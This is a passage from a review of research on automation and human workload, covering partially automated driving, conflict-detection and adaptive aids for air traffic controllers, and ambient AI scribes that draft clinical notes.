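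Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *From Driver to Supervisor*, had 30 people with no experience of automation take three 17-minute drives in a prototype Volkswagen Golf on a test track near Stuttgart. In one they drove by hand. In the other two the car followed the same route at the same speed, but the researchers told people that it needed constant supervision in the Level 2 drive, and that they could relax in the Level 3 drive until it asked them to take over.

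Workload ratings for the Level 2 drive did not differ significantly from those for driving by hand, while ratings for the Level 3 drive were about half those for Level 2. The car drove the same way in both automated drives, except that the Level 2 car drifted slowly out of its lane after seven minutes. The drift may have raised the Level 2 ratings, but most of the difference must come from the duty to watch. Six of the 30 drivers did not notice the drift, so supervision was not always good enough even when it felt as demanding as driving.

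The team also played unexpected sounds, such as laughter or a helicopter, and measured how strongly each driver's brain responded. The response was strongest when people drove by hand and weaker with both kinds of automation. Researchers usually take a weak response to mean that the main task leaves little capacity for the sounds, but that can't easily explain the weak response in the Level 3 drive, which people found easy. Figalová and colleagues suggest that outside sounds matter more to someone who is driving than to a passenger or a supervisor, so drivers of the automated car may have chosen to pay them less attention.

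In a separate analysis of 23 people, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) found that the Level 3 drive also made people sleepier than driving by hand (*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*). Participants' EEGs showed more of the alpha rhythm associated with drowsiness. Drivers who are allowed to stop watching the road do get relief, but they may be drowsy when they have to take over.

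In *Acclimatizing to automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues had nine employees of a car company use Autopilot in a Tesla to follow another car on British motorways for about an hour. The drivers rated their workload at 19 out of 100 on average, and lower in the second half of the trip than in the first. These ratings are little evidence of how much Autopilot reduces workload, because the study had no manual drive for comparison. The drivers had advanced training and might have rated the same trip as easy without Autopilot.

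### Forty-one studies together

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 people in all. It expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine measurements in milliseconds, heartbeats and ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. In the table, a positive number means a higher workload with Level 2.

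| Type of measure | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Bodily signals | +0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Performance, almost always DRT response time | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| All measures together | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |

Vasta and Biondi conclude that the two ways of driving probably impose a similar workload. The overall average difference is close to zero, but it combines measures that point in opposite directions, so it describes neither well. Drivers seem to feel slightly less loaded at Level 2 but respond slightly more slowly. The Tesla owners showed the same pattern more strongly. The difference in ratings may be due to chance, and the difference in performance is small, with only two of the eight studies behind it finding a significant effect. Studies with less precise estimates tended to report larger effects, which suggests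 that some null results were not published, so the true differences may be even smaller.

Ratings also varied more between studies than chance would explain. In the five studies that gave people a side task in both conditions, ratings were clearly lower at Level 2, by 0.58 standard deviations, compared with only 0.06 in the twelve studies without one. This fits the large reductions in workload in Young and Stanton's simulator, where drivers had shapes to compare. Steering competes with a side task for the eyes and hands, so drivers with a side task feel more relief when they no longer have to steer. These results give some support to the second premise, that automation frees capacity for other tasks, but Level 2 drivers are not supposed to take on tasks that draw their eyes from the road.

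Vasta and Biondi found that drivers using Level 2 automation looked less at the road and mirrors and more at the instrument panel and elsewhere, a medium-sized difference (0.51 standard deviations) with no sign of publication bias. The evidence that they also do more side tasks is weaker. The average difference was 0.28, but most of it came from three simulator samples, which averaged 0.76. On real roads, the difference was 0.11 and not significant.

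Individual on-road studies were mixed as well. Dunn and colleagues (2021) tracked the everyday driving of two groups. In a group of 30, drivers were more likely to do something else with their eyes or hands, such as use a phone, when the automation was on, but this was not true in a group of 120. Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed ten drivers for four weeks and found that they handled their phones more with Level 2, but only in the later part of the study, perhaps because people take a while to trust the car enough.

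If drivers look away more but don't feel that their workload is much lower, it is hard to say how much capacity the car has freed. Some of the reduction in workload may come from watching the road less. Glances alone can't show this, since a driver who no longer has to steer may be able to look around more and still see what matters. In the military convoy studies that de Winter and colleagues reviewed, drivers asked to look out for objects spotted more of them when the vehicle drove itself.

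### More load or less alertness?

Researchers have interpreted slow DRT responses in Level 2 cars both as a sign of load and as a sign of drowsiness. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), an American research charity, found slower responses and took them to mean a higher workload, perhaps because drivers were paying more attention to the road than when they drove by hand. The foundation's earlier report, *Drivers arousal and workload under partial vehicle automation*, also used the test to measure how much attention people invested in driving. If this interpretation is right, slow responses are a good sign for safety, but they also suggest that automation does not free the driver's attention.

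Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used the same test to track vigilance, so slower responses would suggest lower vigilance. They measured response times in eight successive periods as people drove four Level 2 cars. Overall, response times did not differ between automated and manual driving, but they increased faster with the automation on.

The two explanations predict different things:

| What to compare | If supervising is demanding | If the driver is losing alertness |
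|---|---|---|
| Busy and quiet roads | Level 2 slows responses more on busy roads | Level 2 slows responses more on quiet roads |
| The first few minutes | Responses are already slower | Responses are about the same or faster |
| Sleepiness ratings and alpha rhythm | No higher than by hand | Higher than by hand |
| Early hazards that the car ignores | The driver notices them | The driver misses more of them |

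The Dutch results favour the first explanation. Autopilot may have slowed people's responses more on the busy road, though that result was borderline. People did not rate themselves sleepier with Autopilot, and their responses did not slow as a drive went on. Each automated stretch lasted only about ten minutes, which leaves little time for drowsiness to set in. Stapel and colleagues point out that Young and Stanton's theory of shrinking capacity does not explain the slowing either, because it still predicts some gain in spare capacity.

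Longer simulator drives support the second explanation, that drivers become drowsy. Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that DRT responses slowed late in an automated drive, while the alpha rhythm rose. In an hour-long drive by Zhao and colleagues (2022), the automated group responded faster for the first ten minutes and had smaller pupils, which suggests that supervising was easier at the start. Both explanations could therefore be right at different points of the same journey, with supervision more likely to be demanding in heavy traffic and to make drivers drowsy on a long, empty road.

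A single measure tracked over time can't separate the two explanations, though, because overload theorists also expect supervisors to get slower as a drive goes on, even if they aren't sleepy. The 30 American drivers who used Level 2 cars for six weeks instead responded faster over time with the automation on, but not when they drove by hand. They may have been getting used to the cars.

To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to vary traffic and drive duration in the same study. The same people would drive for an hour or more by hand and with Level 2, on busy and quiet roads, while researchers recorded EEG and asked about sleepiness. The study would also need hazards that the car does not respond to, like the planned drift on the Stuttgart track, to show whether drivers who respond slowly to a buzzer also supervise poorly. A driver who answers the buzzer late but catches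 the drift is probably busy watching, while one who misses both has more likely stopped watching.

### Longer drives

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton argued that supervising a car is a vigilance task and predicted that drivers would get worse at it over time. In their follow-up, 60 licensed drivers supervised a simulated car for 40 minutes. They did not have to steer or use the pedals, but they had to watch for hazards the car could not detect, which were vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions or intruding into their lane (Rice University, *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers*, 2019). Electronics360 reported that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent over the drive.

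The drivers did worse when hazards could appear in more places or there were more vehicles to check. This suggests that boredom was not the main problem, since having more to watch should have helped. They also reported high workload and stress. Saxby's students had rated an automated drive as light work, but they only had to wait for a symbol to change, while Greenlee's drivers had to judge whether another car was in a dangerous place.

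In 2022, Greenlee and colleagues added a group who drove by hand, in a 40-minute experiment with 26 students. The two groups' overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly, although those who drove by hand found it more physically demanding. This is consistent with automation reducing only the driver's physical work, but a study this small could miss a fairly large reduction in overall workload.

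Automation could also reduce workload more on a long journey, since the reduction in Saxby's experiment became statistically significant only after 50 minutes. Few experiments last long enough to test this on real roads. The studies that de Winter and colleagues reviewed averaged one hour of driving, including training, and none exceeded three hours.

Most on-road experiments also tell people when to switch the automation on. Among the workload studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, only Cooper and colleagues (2023) let people decide for themselves and drive without an experimenter in the car. They judged workload from signs of fatigue on video, and found more of these signs when they had instructed people to use Level 2 than when people drove as they liked. Drivers might choose automation where it helps them and avoid it where supervising is hard work, such as in heavy rain or roadworks.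 Experiments that dictate when to use it would then overstate how much workload it adds in daily life. But drivers who are free to choose can also switch it on to look at a phone, which would lower their workload ratings because they were paying less attention to the road.

Some newer research on real roads aims to estimate the driver's state during the journey. *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026) builds a separate model for each person from drives in an experimental Level 2 car on public highways, because people's bodily signals differ so much that a model of the average driver misses a lot. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* takes a similar approach with wearable sensors and defines the states by driving scenario. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues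 (2025) compared partial automation with manual driving over time in *Mind the road*, a laboratory study in which 28 people wore a light, mobile EEG sensor for two simulated one-hour drives.

Systems like these will have to distinguish overloaded drivers from drowsy ones, a problem that has divided researchers over the DRT. An overloaded driver needs fewer demands, perhaps a silenced phone or a longer gap to the car ahead, while a drowsy one needs a break or something to do. Defining these states by the driving scenario does not show which one a driver is in, because the same quiet motorway can leave one person alert and send another to sleep.

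## Air traffic controllers with conflict detection and decision aids

Drivers can leave partial automation switched off on a difficult road, but air traffic controllers have to handle whatever traffic arrives, and it arrives unevenly. One controller, or a team of two, manages a block of airspace called a sector, which can take only as many aircraft as they can handle at the busiest moment of the day. A tool that reduces workload only in quiet hours does not raise that limit, so air traffic control is a good test of the fourth premise, that relief comes when the operator is busiest.

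### What controllers do and which parts the tools take over

The top priority for controllers who handle high-altitude traffic between airports is to keep aircraft apart. Two aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to come within five nautical miles of each other while less than 1,000 feet apart in height. Controllers scan the radar display for such pairs and resolve each conflict by telling a pilot to change altitude, heading or speed. A change of altitude takes one instruction, while sending an aircraft around another takes two because the controller must later put it back on course.

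The rest of the job is mostly coordination and communication. When an aircraft nears the edge of the sector, the controller offers it to the next controller, who accepts it. The first controller then gives the pilot a new radio frequency, and the pilot checks in on it. This handoff is simple, but almost every aircraft needs one when it enters the sector and another when it leaves.

Detecting conflicts gets harder faster than traffic grows, because controllers look for conflicts between pairs of aircraft, and n aircraft form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In one NASA simulation, the sector held at most 18 aircraft under current traffic and 22 under heavier traffic. That 22 per cent increase in aircraft raised the number of pairs by 51 per cent, from 153 to 231. Controllers don't examine every pair, since they see the traffic as patterns and usually keep eastbound and westbound aircraft at different altitudes.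 Still, the growth in pairs helps to explain why designers chose to automate conflict detection.

Three kinds of tool help with conflicts. A conflict probe projects each aircraft's path forward, typically about 20 minutes, and lists the pairs that will come too close. A trial planner lets the controller try a new route or altitude on the screen before giving the instruction. A resolution adviser proposes an instruction, and some versions send it to the cockpit. Other software can do the handoffs.

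### Clumsy automation

Wiener called automation clumsy when it helps in quiet periods and adds work in busy ones. In his studies of airline crews in the 1980s, many pilots said automation had not reduced their workload and had increased it during the critical parts of a flight. He found that busy crews often turned the automation off.

Average workload can fall even when peak workload rises. Suppose a controller works seven quiet hours and one busy hour, and rates the workload at 30 in each quiet hour and 85 in the busy one (the numbers are invented). With a new tool, the quiet hours fall to 15 and the busy hour rises to 90. The mean for the shift falls by a third, from 36.9 to 24.4, while the peak rises by five points. An employer comparing averages would buy the tool, although it brings the controller closer to overload in the only hour when overload was likely.

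Controllers already smooth out some of these peaks themselves. *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection* (Claudatos, 2018) describes a simulation by Lee, Mercer and Callantine in which retired controllers dropped less essential tasks, such as tidying the labels on the screen, as traffic built up. They did this before they were overloaded and returned to the tasks when traffic eased. Controllers are likely to drop a tool that needs attention in the same way.

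### A conflict probe in light and heavy traffic

Researchers testing the fourth premise have to try the tool in light and heavy traffic, and should look at the highest rating as well as the mean. Willems and Heiney (2002) did both in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which expected traffic to grow by up to 60 per cent within a decade.

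Sixteen certified controllers worked simulated traffic in pairs, as controllers do in busy American sectors. The radar controller talks to pilots and directs aircraft, while the data controller helps watch the radar and coordinates with other sectors. Each person worked both positions, in light and heavy traffic, with three sets of equipment: paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts (limited automation), and a conflict probe with a trial planner (full automation). They rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes.

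Mean workload ratings tended to rise slightly with more automation. The highest rating in each run was significantly higher with full automation than with limited automation, though neither differed significantly from paper. Controllers said afterwards that they had worked harder with full automation than with paper. They also tended to think they had performed worse with more automation, especially in heavy traffic, but any differences the expert observers saw between the conditions favoured automation.

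The eye-tracking data help explain the extra load. With paper, data controllers looked mostly at the radar. With full automation, they looked more at the probe's display and so had less time to help the radar controller. In heavy traffic, when the radar controller needed that help, the data controller had to choose between the two jobs, and Willems and Heiney saw controllers leave the tool unused. The tool was meant for heavy traffic, but controllers said they trusted it least then, although its calculations had not changed.

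The controllers were new to the probe, and a few days of training cannot make it as easy to use as the paper strips they had used for years. Willems and Heiney thought practice might reduce the load, but their experiment could not show whether it would. Practice would not, however, remove the conflict between the data controller's two jobs. Willems and Heiney concluded that the tool would probably go unused at high traffic unless the controllers' roles changed.

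The ratings may also understate peak workload. Under the rating instructions, leaving tasks unfinished corresponded to a score near the top of the scale. Controllers in heavy traffic left some tasks unfinished, yet on average they rated their workload as moderate.

### False alerts

A probe also adds work when it is wrong. It projects paths 20 minutes ahead, and in that time the wind can differ from the forecast, or a controller can give an instruction that removes the conflict before it develops. The controller still has to check each alert by finding the two aircraft, judging whether they will come too close, and comparing that judgement with the tool's prediction.

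False alerts tend to be most frequent when the controller is busiest. As an invented example, suppose a probe wrongly flags 5 per cent of the pairs of aircraft on the screen and each false alert takes half a minute to dismiss. With 18 aircraft there would be about eight false alerts, or four minutes of work, and with 22 there would be about 12, or six minutes. The real error rate depends on how the aircraft are flying, but any probe that wrongly flags a constant share of pairs will add work faster than traffic grows.

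Designers can reduce false alerts by making the probe less sensitive, but then it misses more real conflicts. Controllers can reduce their work by ignoring alerts, but that defeats the purpose of the probe. Willems and Heiney list high false alarm rates among the reasons operators neglect problems that a machine has pointed out.

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a conflict aid in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots choose more of their own routes. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. The same paper is listed in the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments as showing no relation between automation and workload, so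 the reduction in workload is probably not dependable.

### Taking whole tasks away

Willems and Heiney's tool gave controllers something extra to watch. In 2015, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center instead tested removing tasks entirely. They ran two simulations of a busy sector near Cleveland, each with eight retired controllers averaging about 25 years' experience. (Both simulations probably used the same eight people, because the averages match so closely.) Traffic was at current levels or 20 per cent above them, and the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6 every three minutes. The table below shows ratings from hour-long runs.

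In the first simulation, the controllers' main job was to mark pairs of aircraft that would come into conflict. They didn't have to resolve the conflicts. They also handled handoffs and check-ins in some runs, while software did so in others. Claudatos analysed these runs. In the second simulation, controllers resolved conflicts, and in some runs software took over finding them. Mercer, Gabets and colleagues report the workload results in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*

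| Task the software took over | Traffic | Workload without it | Workload with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoffs and check-ins | Current | 3.03 | 2.81 | 0.22 |
| Handoffs and check-ins | 20% higher | 3.57 | 3.21 | 0.36 |
| Detecting conflicts | Current | 2.48 | 1.69 | 0.79 |
| Detecting conflicts | 20% higher | 3.12 | 2.11 | 1.01 |

Automating routine tasks and automating conflict detection both reduced workload more when traffic was heavier, which is consistent with the fourth premise, but the evidence is much weaker for routine tasks. For those tasks, the reductions were not statistically significant at either traffic level (p = 0.07 and 0.09), nor was the difference between them, and eight people are too few to detect a modest effect. For conflict detection, the reductions were significant at both traffic levels. Heavier traffic significantly raised the controllers' workload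 when they looked for conflicts themselves, but not when the software did it.

The software reduced workload so much in the second simulation partly because the researchers blacked out the aircraft on the radar display until the software found a conflict, then showed all the traffic with the conflicting pair highlighted. The controllers had nothing to watch for much of the hour. No airspace would operate like this, and the researchers never meant it as a working design. But workload ratings fell by about a third when the watching stopped, which gives an idea of how much of the workload controllers feel comes from watching. A real conflict probe would reduce workload less, because the controller would still be responsible for any conflict it missed.

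In a European experiment, controllers remained responsible for the traffic, and the detection aid saved them very little work. As part of SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, Martin and Imbert (2012), in *Introduction of a More Automated Environment in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, had 12 working controllers, in pairs, handle two-hour samples of traffic at 130 per cent of the current level. One tool listed upcoming conflicts on a timeline. The other detected conflicts 20 to 30 minutes ahead and removed some through small speed changes, from 6 per cent slower to 3 per cent faster, which pilots could accept or reject. The pairs worked with neither tool, each one alone, and both.

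With only the list of conflicts, the controllers gave nearly the same ratings during the run as they did with no tool. Their number of instructions, time on the radio, and peaks in pupil size were also similar. A questionnaire at the end showed a small improvement. With the conflict solver, all these measures fell. Martin and Imbert give no test statistics. They tried only one traffic level, which was heavier than the controllers were used to, so their results can't show whether the solver reduced workload more as traffic grew.

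The difference between the tools makes sense, because the list helped with only one step, while the solver removed conflicts before the controllers had to deal with them. With the list, controllers still had to check each conflict, think of a solution and talk to the pilots. The solver also saved radio time, which is scarce in a busy sector because controllers can talk to only one pilot at a time.

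### What controllers lose along with the task

Handing over a task can also make the remaining work harder. In the first NASA simulation, controllers marked conflicts later when software did everything else. Edwards, Homola and colleagues, in *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller*, found that, in the runs with heavier traffic, controllers took 340 seconds on average to mark a conflict when detection was their only job, against 282 seconds when they also handled the routine tasks. Their workload was lowest when they only detected conflicts, but they were also slower to answer questions about the traffic.

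Edwards and colleagues suggest that the controllers had too little to do and lost track of the traffic. They also suggest, more favourably, that controllers with time to spare wait to see whether a conflict is real, which avoids moving aircraft unnecessarily. The share of conflicts missed fits the second explanation better. Claudatos reports that in heavier traffic, controllers missed 11 per cent of conflicts when they did the routine tasks by hand and 4 per cent when software did them. With eight people and about 11 conflicts each, that is roughly ten missed conflicts compared with four, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the controllers used some of the freed capacity to watch more carefully.

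It is also uncertain whether controllers respond more slowly when software finds conflicts for them. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues pooled hour-long runs with shorter ones from the second simulation. When controllers found a conflict themselves, they gave an instruction to fix it within 30 seconds in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent when software found it. In the hour-long runs alone, the two figures were almost equal, and controllers whose software found the conflicts tended to be faster on average. Screen clutter may also have affected the results, because aircraft labels could overlap when the traffic reappeared.

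In the recordings, controllers who found their own conflicts sometimes waited so that an instruction would fit into a larger plan for the sector, while those who relied on the software tended to fix each conflict as soon as it appeared. Mercer and colleagues connect this difference with the "substitution myth", the mistaken belief that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest.

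Controllers who only monitor traffic may also be slower to detect conflicts. Claudatos summarises an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) in which controllers looked for conflicts and did routine tasks in moderate and heavy traffic. In one condition they also controlled the aircraft, and in the other they only monitored them. They detected the same number of conflicts in both conditions, but took much longer when they only monitored heavy traffic. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings were no lower when they only monitored.

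Willems and Truitt, by contrast, had found that controllers rated their workload lower when they only watched. The results may differ because Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers still had to do handoffs while monitoring, whereas Willems and Truitt's talked to nobody. If so, part of the relief Willems and Truitt found came from not having to talk to anyone, and controllers who monitor aircraft but still coordinate with other sectors should expect less relief.

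The timing of an intervention matters most under management by exception, when pilots or software separate the aircraft and the controller steps in only if something is going wrong. Stepping in early may interrupt a flight that would have been fine, but waiting until the problem is obvious leaves less time to solve it, and the controller may have several other aircraft to deal with by then. Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* by teaching controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of such a system. Automation can therefore take over the easy part of the job and leave the controller with a harder one, which was Bainbridge's earlier objection.

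### When the automation can't cope

Control room operators may be busiest when something unexpected happens, which is also when automation is most likely to need their help. Rail signallers, who set the routes for trains, face the same problem. Claudatos describes a 2015 experiment by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson in which six signallers worked at a replica of a signalling workstation. They set every route themselves, used pre-approved automatic routes, or used Automatic Route Setting, software that plans routes and detects conflicts between trains. Halfway through each session, the researchers caused a disruption.

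Workload was consistently lower with Automatic Route Setting, and most signallers performed better with some automation. Two of the six did better with the simpler automatic routes. But workload rose most steeply after the disruption for signallers using the most advanced system, which Balfe and colleagues attribute to the effort of getting back into the job. Signallers spent more time watching passively with that system than with the other two, though individuals differed a lot. After the disruption, they watched about as actively with all three.

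These results don't show clumsy automation in Wiener's sense, because a steep rise in workload from a low starting point can still end below the workload of someone who has been setting routes by hand all along. The signallers did lose a gradual approach to the peak, and people are more likely to make mistakes when they have to absorb a new situation while already behind. According to Claudatos, the students in Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule experiment also had the sharpest rise in workload when they returned to manual control after using the most automation.

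*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a European simulation in which advanced tools fail during dense air traffic. Controllers handle more than 15 aircraft at a time, with up to three conflicts at once, for 24 minutes. They have advanced tools, including a solver that changes aircraft speeds, for the first eight minutes and ordinary tools for the next eight. The advanced tools then return but malfunction. This is a harder test than a session in which the automation always works. However, the order is fixed, so controllers have already worked for 16 minutes when the tools fail, and a rise in workload could be partly due to fatigue.

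### Help that switches on when needed

If help matters most at busy moments, one option is to provide it only then, which researchers call adaptive automation. An adaptive system switches itself on, because asking operators to do it gives them another task when they are busiest. Willems and Heiney cite an experiment in which operators who had to start the automation themselves after an unexpected rise in workload made more errors on their other tasks.

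Hilburn and colleagues' experiments in the 1990s suggested that adaptive help could lead to better air traffic control than either manual work or automation that stayed on throughout. Help that waits for signs of overload may come too late, since the controller has to take in the advice while already overloaded. Researchers at Delft University of Technology therefore tried to trigger help earlier. In *Adaptive automation based on air traffic controller decision making*, the system assessed the quality of the controller's decisions and stepped in before workload rose. Controllers worked more safely and efficiently with it than without it, though the researchers had reservations about settings that made it step in more often. A later Delft experiment, *Evaluation of a decision based invocation strategy*, used a simplified version of the job. The system offered solutions to conflicts when controllers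 passed a threshold of "self-complicating" decisions, which make their own traffic harder to manage.

The most developed recent European project is CODA, a digital assistant for controllers, which SESAR funded from September 2023 to February 2026. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, explain how it works. The system estimates traffic, the demands of the current tasks and the controller's state, both now and a short time ahead, and chooses one of three modes:

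- In manual mode, it monitors the situation and gives information.
- In the lighter proactive mode, it recommends an action and the controller confirms it, which is management by consent.
- In the stronger mode, it starts an action and tells the controller, who can veto it. This is management by exception.

The assistant handles only supporting tasks, while controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft and resolving conflicts. This makes it safer than a system that takes over separation, but limits how much it can reduce workload. In the NASA simulations, automating the routine tasks reduced workload far less than automating conflict detection did.

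CODA's notice of its final results reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue in simulations with controllers, along with favourable comments on task allocation. These are the project's own early-stage results. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) places the project at technology readiness level 2, on a scale where 9 means a proven working system. Estimating the controller's state is likely to be the hardest part to get right, because the assistant, like the systems that monitor drivers, has to distinguish overload from boredom.

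### Spare capacity or more traffic?

According to Hilburn and Jorna, designers have wanted these tools to let each controller handle more aircraft. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues write in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* that a predicted staff shortage in Sweden adds to the pressure to do this.

The NASA ratings give a rough idea of what would happen if airlines used the reduction in workload to add flights. Controllers who did the routine tasks by hand at current traffic levels rated their workload at 3.03. With software doing those tasks and traffic 20 per cent higher, they rated it at 3.21, so the extra aircraft would have more than offset the reduction. With automated conflict detection, the rating still fell, from 2.48 by hand at current levels to 2.11 with the software in heavier traffic, but only because the controllers had stopped watching the radar.

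Handling larger increases in traffic depends on software that also resolves conflicts. Prevot, Homola and Mercer (2008), whose simulation Claudatos summarises, tested retired controllers and students at one, two and three times current traffic in a pair of combined sectors. Software detected the conflicts in every condition. Participants either planned their own solutions with a trial planner or could also use a resolver that suggested solutions. At triple traffic, they could manage only with the resolver. Without it, they resolved the fewest conflicts, caused the longest delays and gave their highest workload ratings.

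The retired controllers used the resolver almost every time, though slightly less often at the lowest traffic level. When they had time to work out their own solutions, these delayed flights less than the fully automated system's did. So the resolver was of little use in quiet traffic and essential in the heaviest, the reverse of clumsy automation. Even with the resolver, their workload ratings rose as the researchers added aircraft.

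In all these experiments, the researchers set the amount of traffic, so a reduction in workload could appear only as a lower rating or better control of the same aircraft. In a working centre, managers can raise the number of flights a sector accepts, and controllers may never feel the relief measured in a simulation. Veyrié and colleagues expect CODA to reduce controllers' routine work, and say the project has not demonstrated a gain in airspace capacity.

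## Clinicians with AI scribes that draft their notes

Most of the evidence on air traffic control comes from simulators, but clinicians use AI scribes with real patients, and their record systems log how long they spend on each kind of work. Doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026). Software that did most of this writing could free a lot of time.

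An ambient scribe records and transcribes the conversation between clinician and patient, then drafts a note of the visit. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft. JUCM's *AI Scribes Reduce Workload, Burnout Among Clinicians* describes a product that lets clinicians highlight part of a draft to see the transcript or hear the recording it is based on.

Clinicians who use AI scribes check notes instead of writing them. This case favours automation because the clinician was in the room and knows what the draft should contain, so Bainbridge's objection about judging the machine is weak here. The draft still saves work only if reading and correcting it takes less effort than writing the note.

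### Minutes saved

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports one of the first randomised trials, which UCLA ran with 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. For two months from November 2024, a third had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had a scribe called Nabla, and a third worked as usual. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes than the control group. Those with DAX spent 1.7 per cent less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

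Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, so the time saved in those visits was probably greater than the average across all visits. If Nabla's whole effect came from the 29.5 per cent of visits in which physicians used it, and those visits were otherwise typical, it cut note time in them by about a third (9.5/0.295 = 32 per cent).

A University of Wisconsin team tested an AI scribe in a stepped-wedge trial, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but starts at a randomly assigned time. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that giving the scribe to everyone at once was impractical. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that, over 24 weeks, the 66 clinicians spent 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less a day on notes with the scribe. They also worked half an hour less a day outside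 clinic hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the top 3 per cent of daily observations.

In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers at Duke try two products in random order. One saved 3.2 minutes a day more than the other, and neither made much difference to after-hours work. The randomisation compared the products with each other, so the trial gives weaker evidence on how either compares with having no scribe.

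The *JAMA* study is much larger, though not randomised. Five American academic medical centres gave scribes to 1,809 clinicians, most of whom had chosen to have one, and Rotenstein and colleagues compared them with 6,772 clinicians who had none. They subtracted the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes (10 per cent) on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes (3 per cent) in the record system overall. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

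Some summaries get the units wrong. For example, 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time* gives the savings as minutes per encounter. At that rate, ten visits would eliminate the 2.7 hours that adopters previously spent on notes per eight scheduled hours.

In the unadjusted averages, documentation time fell by about 7 minutes among adopters and rose by about 7 minutes among their colleagues, so part of the saving was an increase that adopters avoided. Only about a third of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits. They saved more, at 27.3 minutes, or about 16 per cent of their earlier documentation time.

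These savings are modest compared with those in a simulation. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers spent 36.3 per cent of a simulated visit on documentation without a scribe and 11.2 per cent with one, a reduction of 69 per cent. Real notes probably contain more that the conversation doesn't supply, and clinicians in real clinics leave the scribe off for many visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a human scribe programme in two emergency departments that cut documentation time by 36 per cent, which is also more than the *JAMA* average.

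In October, Bruce (2026) also reported in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that clinicians' after-hours record work fell by up to 16.6 per cent. In November, Wong (2026) described a study in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* in which clinicians with scribes spent modestly less time documenting but produced longer notes. Longer notes could shift some of the saved work to whoever reads the record next.

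### Felt load

Clinicians report more relief than the time they save would suggest. The UCLA trial measured task load on a four-item scale related to the NASA-TLX and scored from 0 to 400. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the trial's preprint, reports a reduction of 35.8 points for the two products combined, compared with the control group. That is about 9 points per item on a scale of 0 to 100 (confidence interval 2 to 16). The physicians with DAX, who saved no measurable time, reported at least as much relief as those with Nabla.

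Studies without a control group find larger effects. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians in six American health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. Their rating of the mental load of writing notes fell by 2.64 points on a 10-point scale. The share reporting burnout fell by about 13 percentage points, from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent. The researchers report 74 per cent lower odds of burnout, based on their statistical model. A direct calculation from the two percentages gives a drop in the odds of about 41 per cent.

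| Study | Time | Felt load or burnout |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, randomised, 238 physicians | 9.5% less note time with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | Task load 32 points lower out of 400 with Nabla, 40 lower with DAX |
| Wisconsin, randomised start dates, 66 clinicians | 0.36 hours a day less on notes | Exhaustion and disengagement 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale |
| Duke, two products in random order, 160 clinicians | One product saved 3.2 minutes a day more than the other | Burnout fell with both, with no meaningful difference between them |
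| Six health systems, before and after, 263 clinicians | 0.9 hours a week less after-hours documentation, from surveys | Load of notes 2.64 points lower on a 10-point scale; burnout 51.9% to 38.8% |
| Five academic centres, adopters and colleagues, 8,581 clinicians | 16 minutes less documentation per eight scheduled hours | Not measured |

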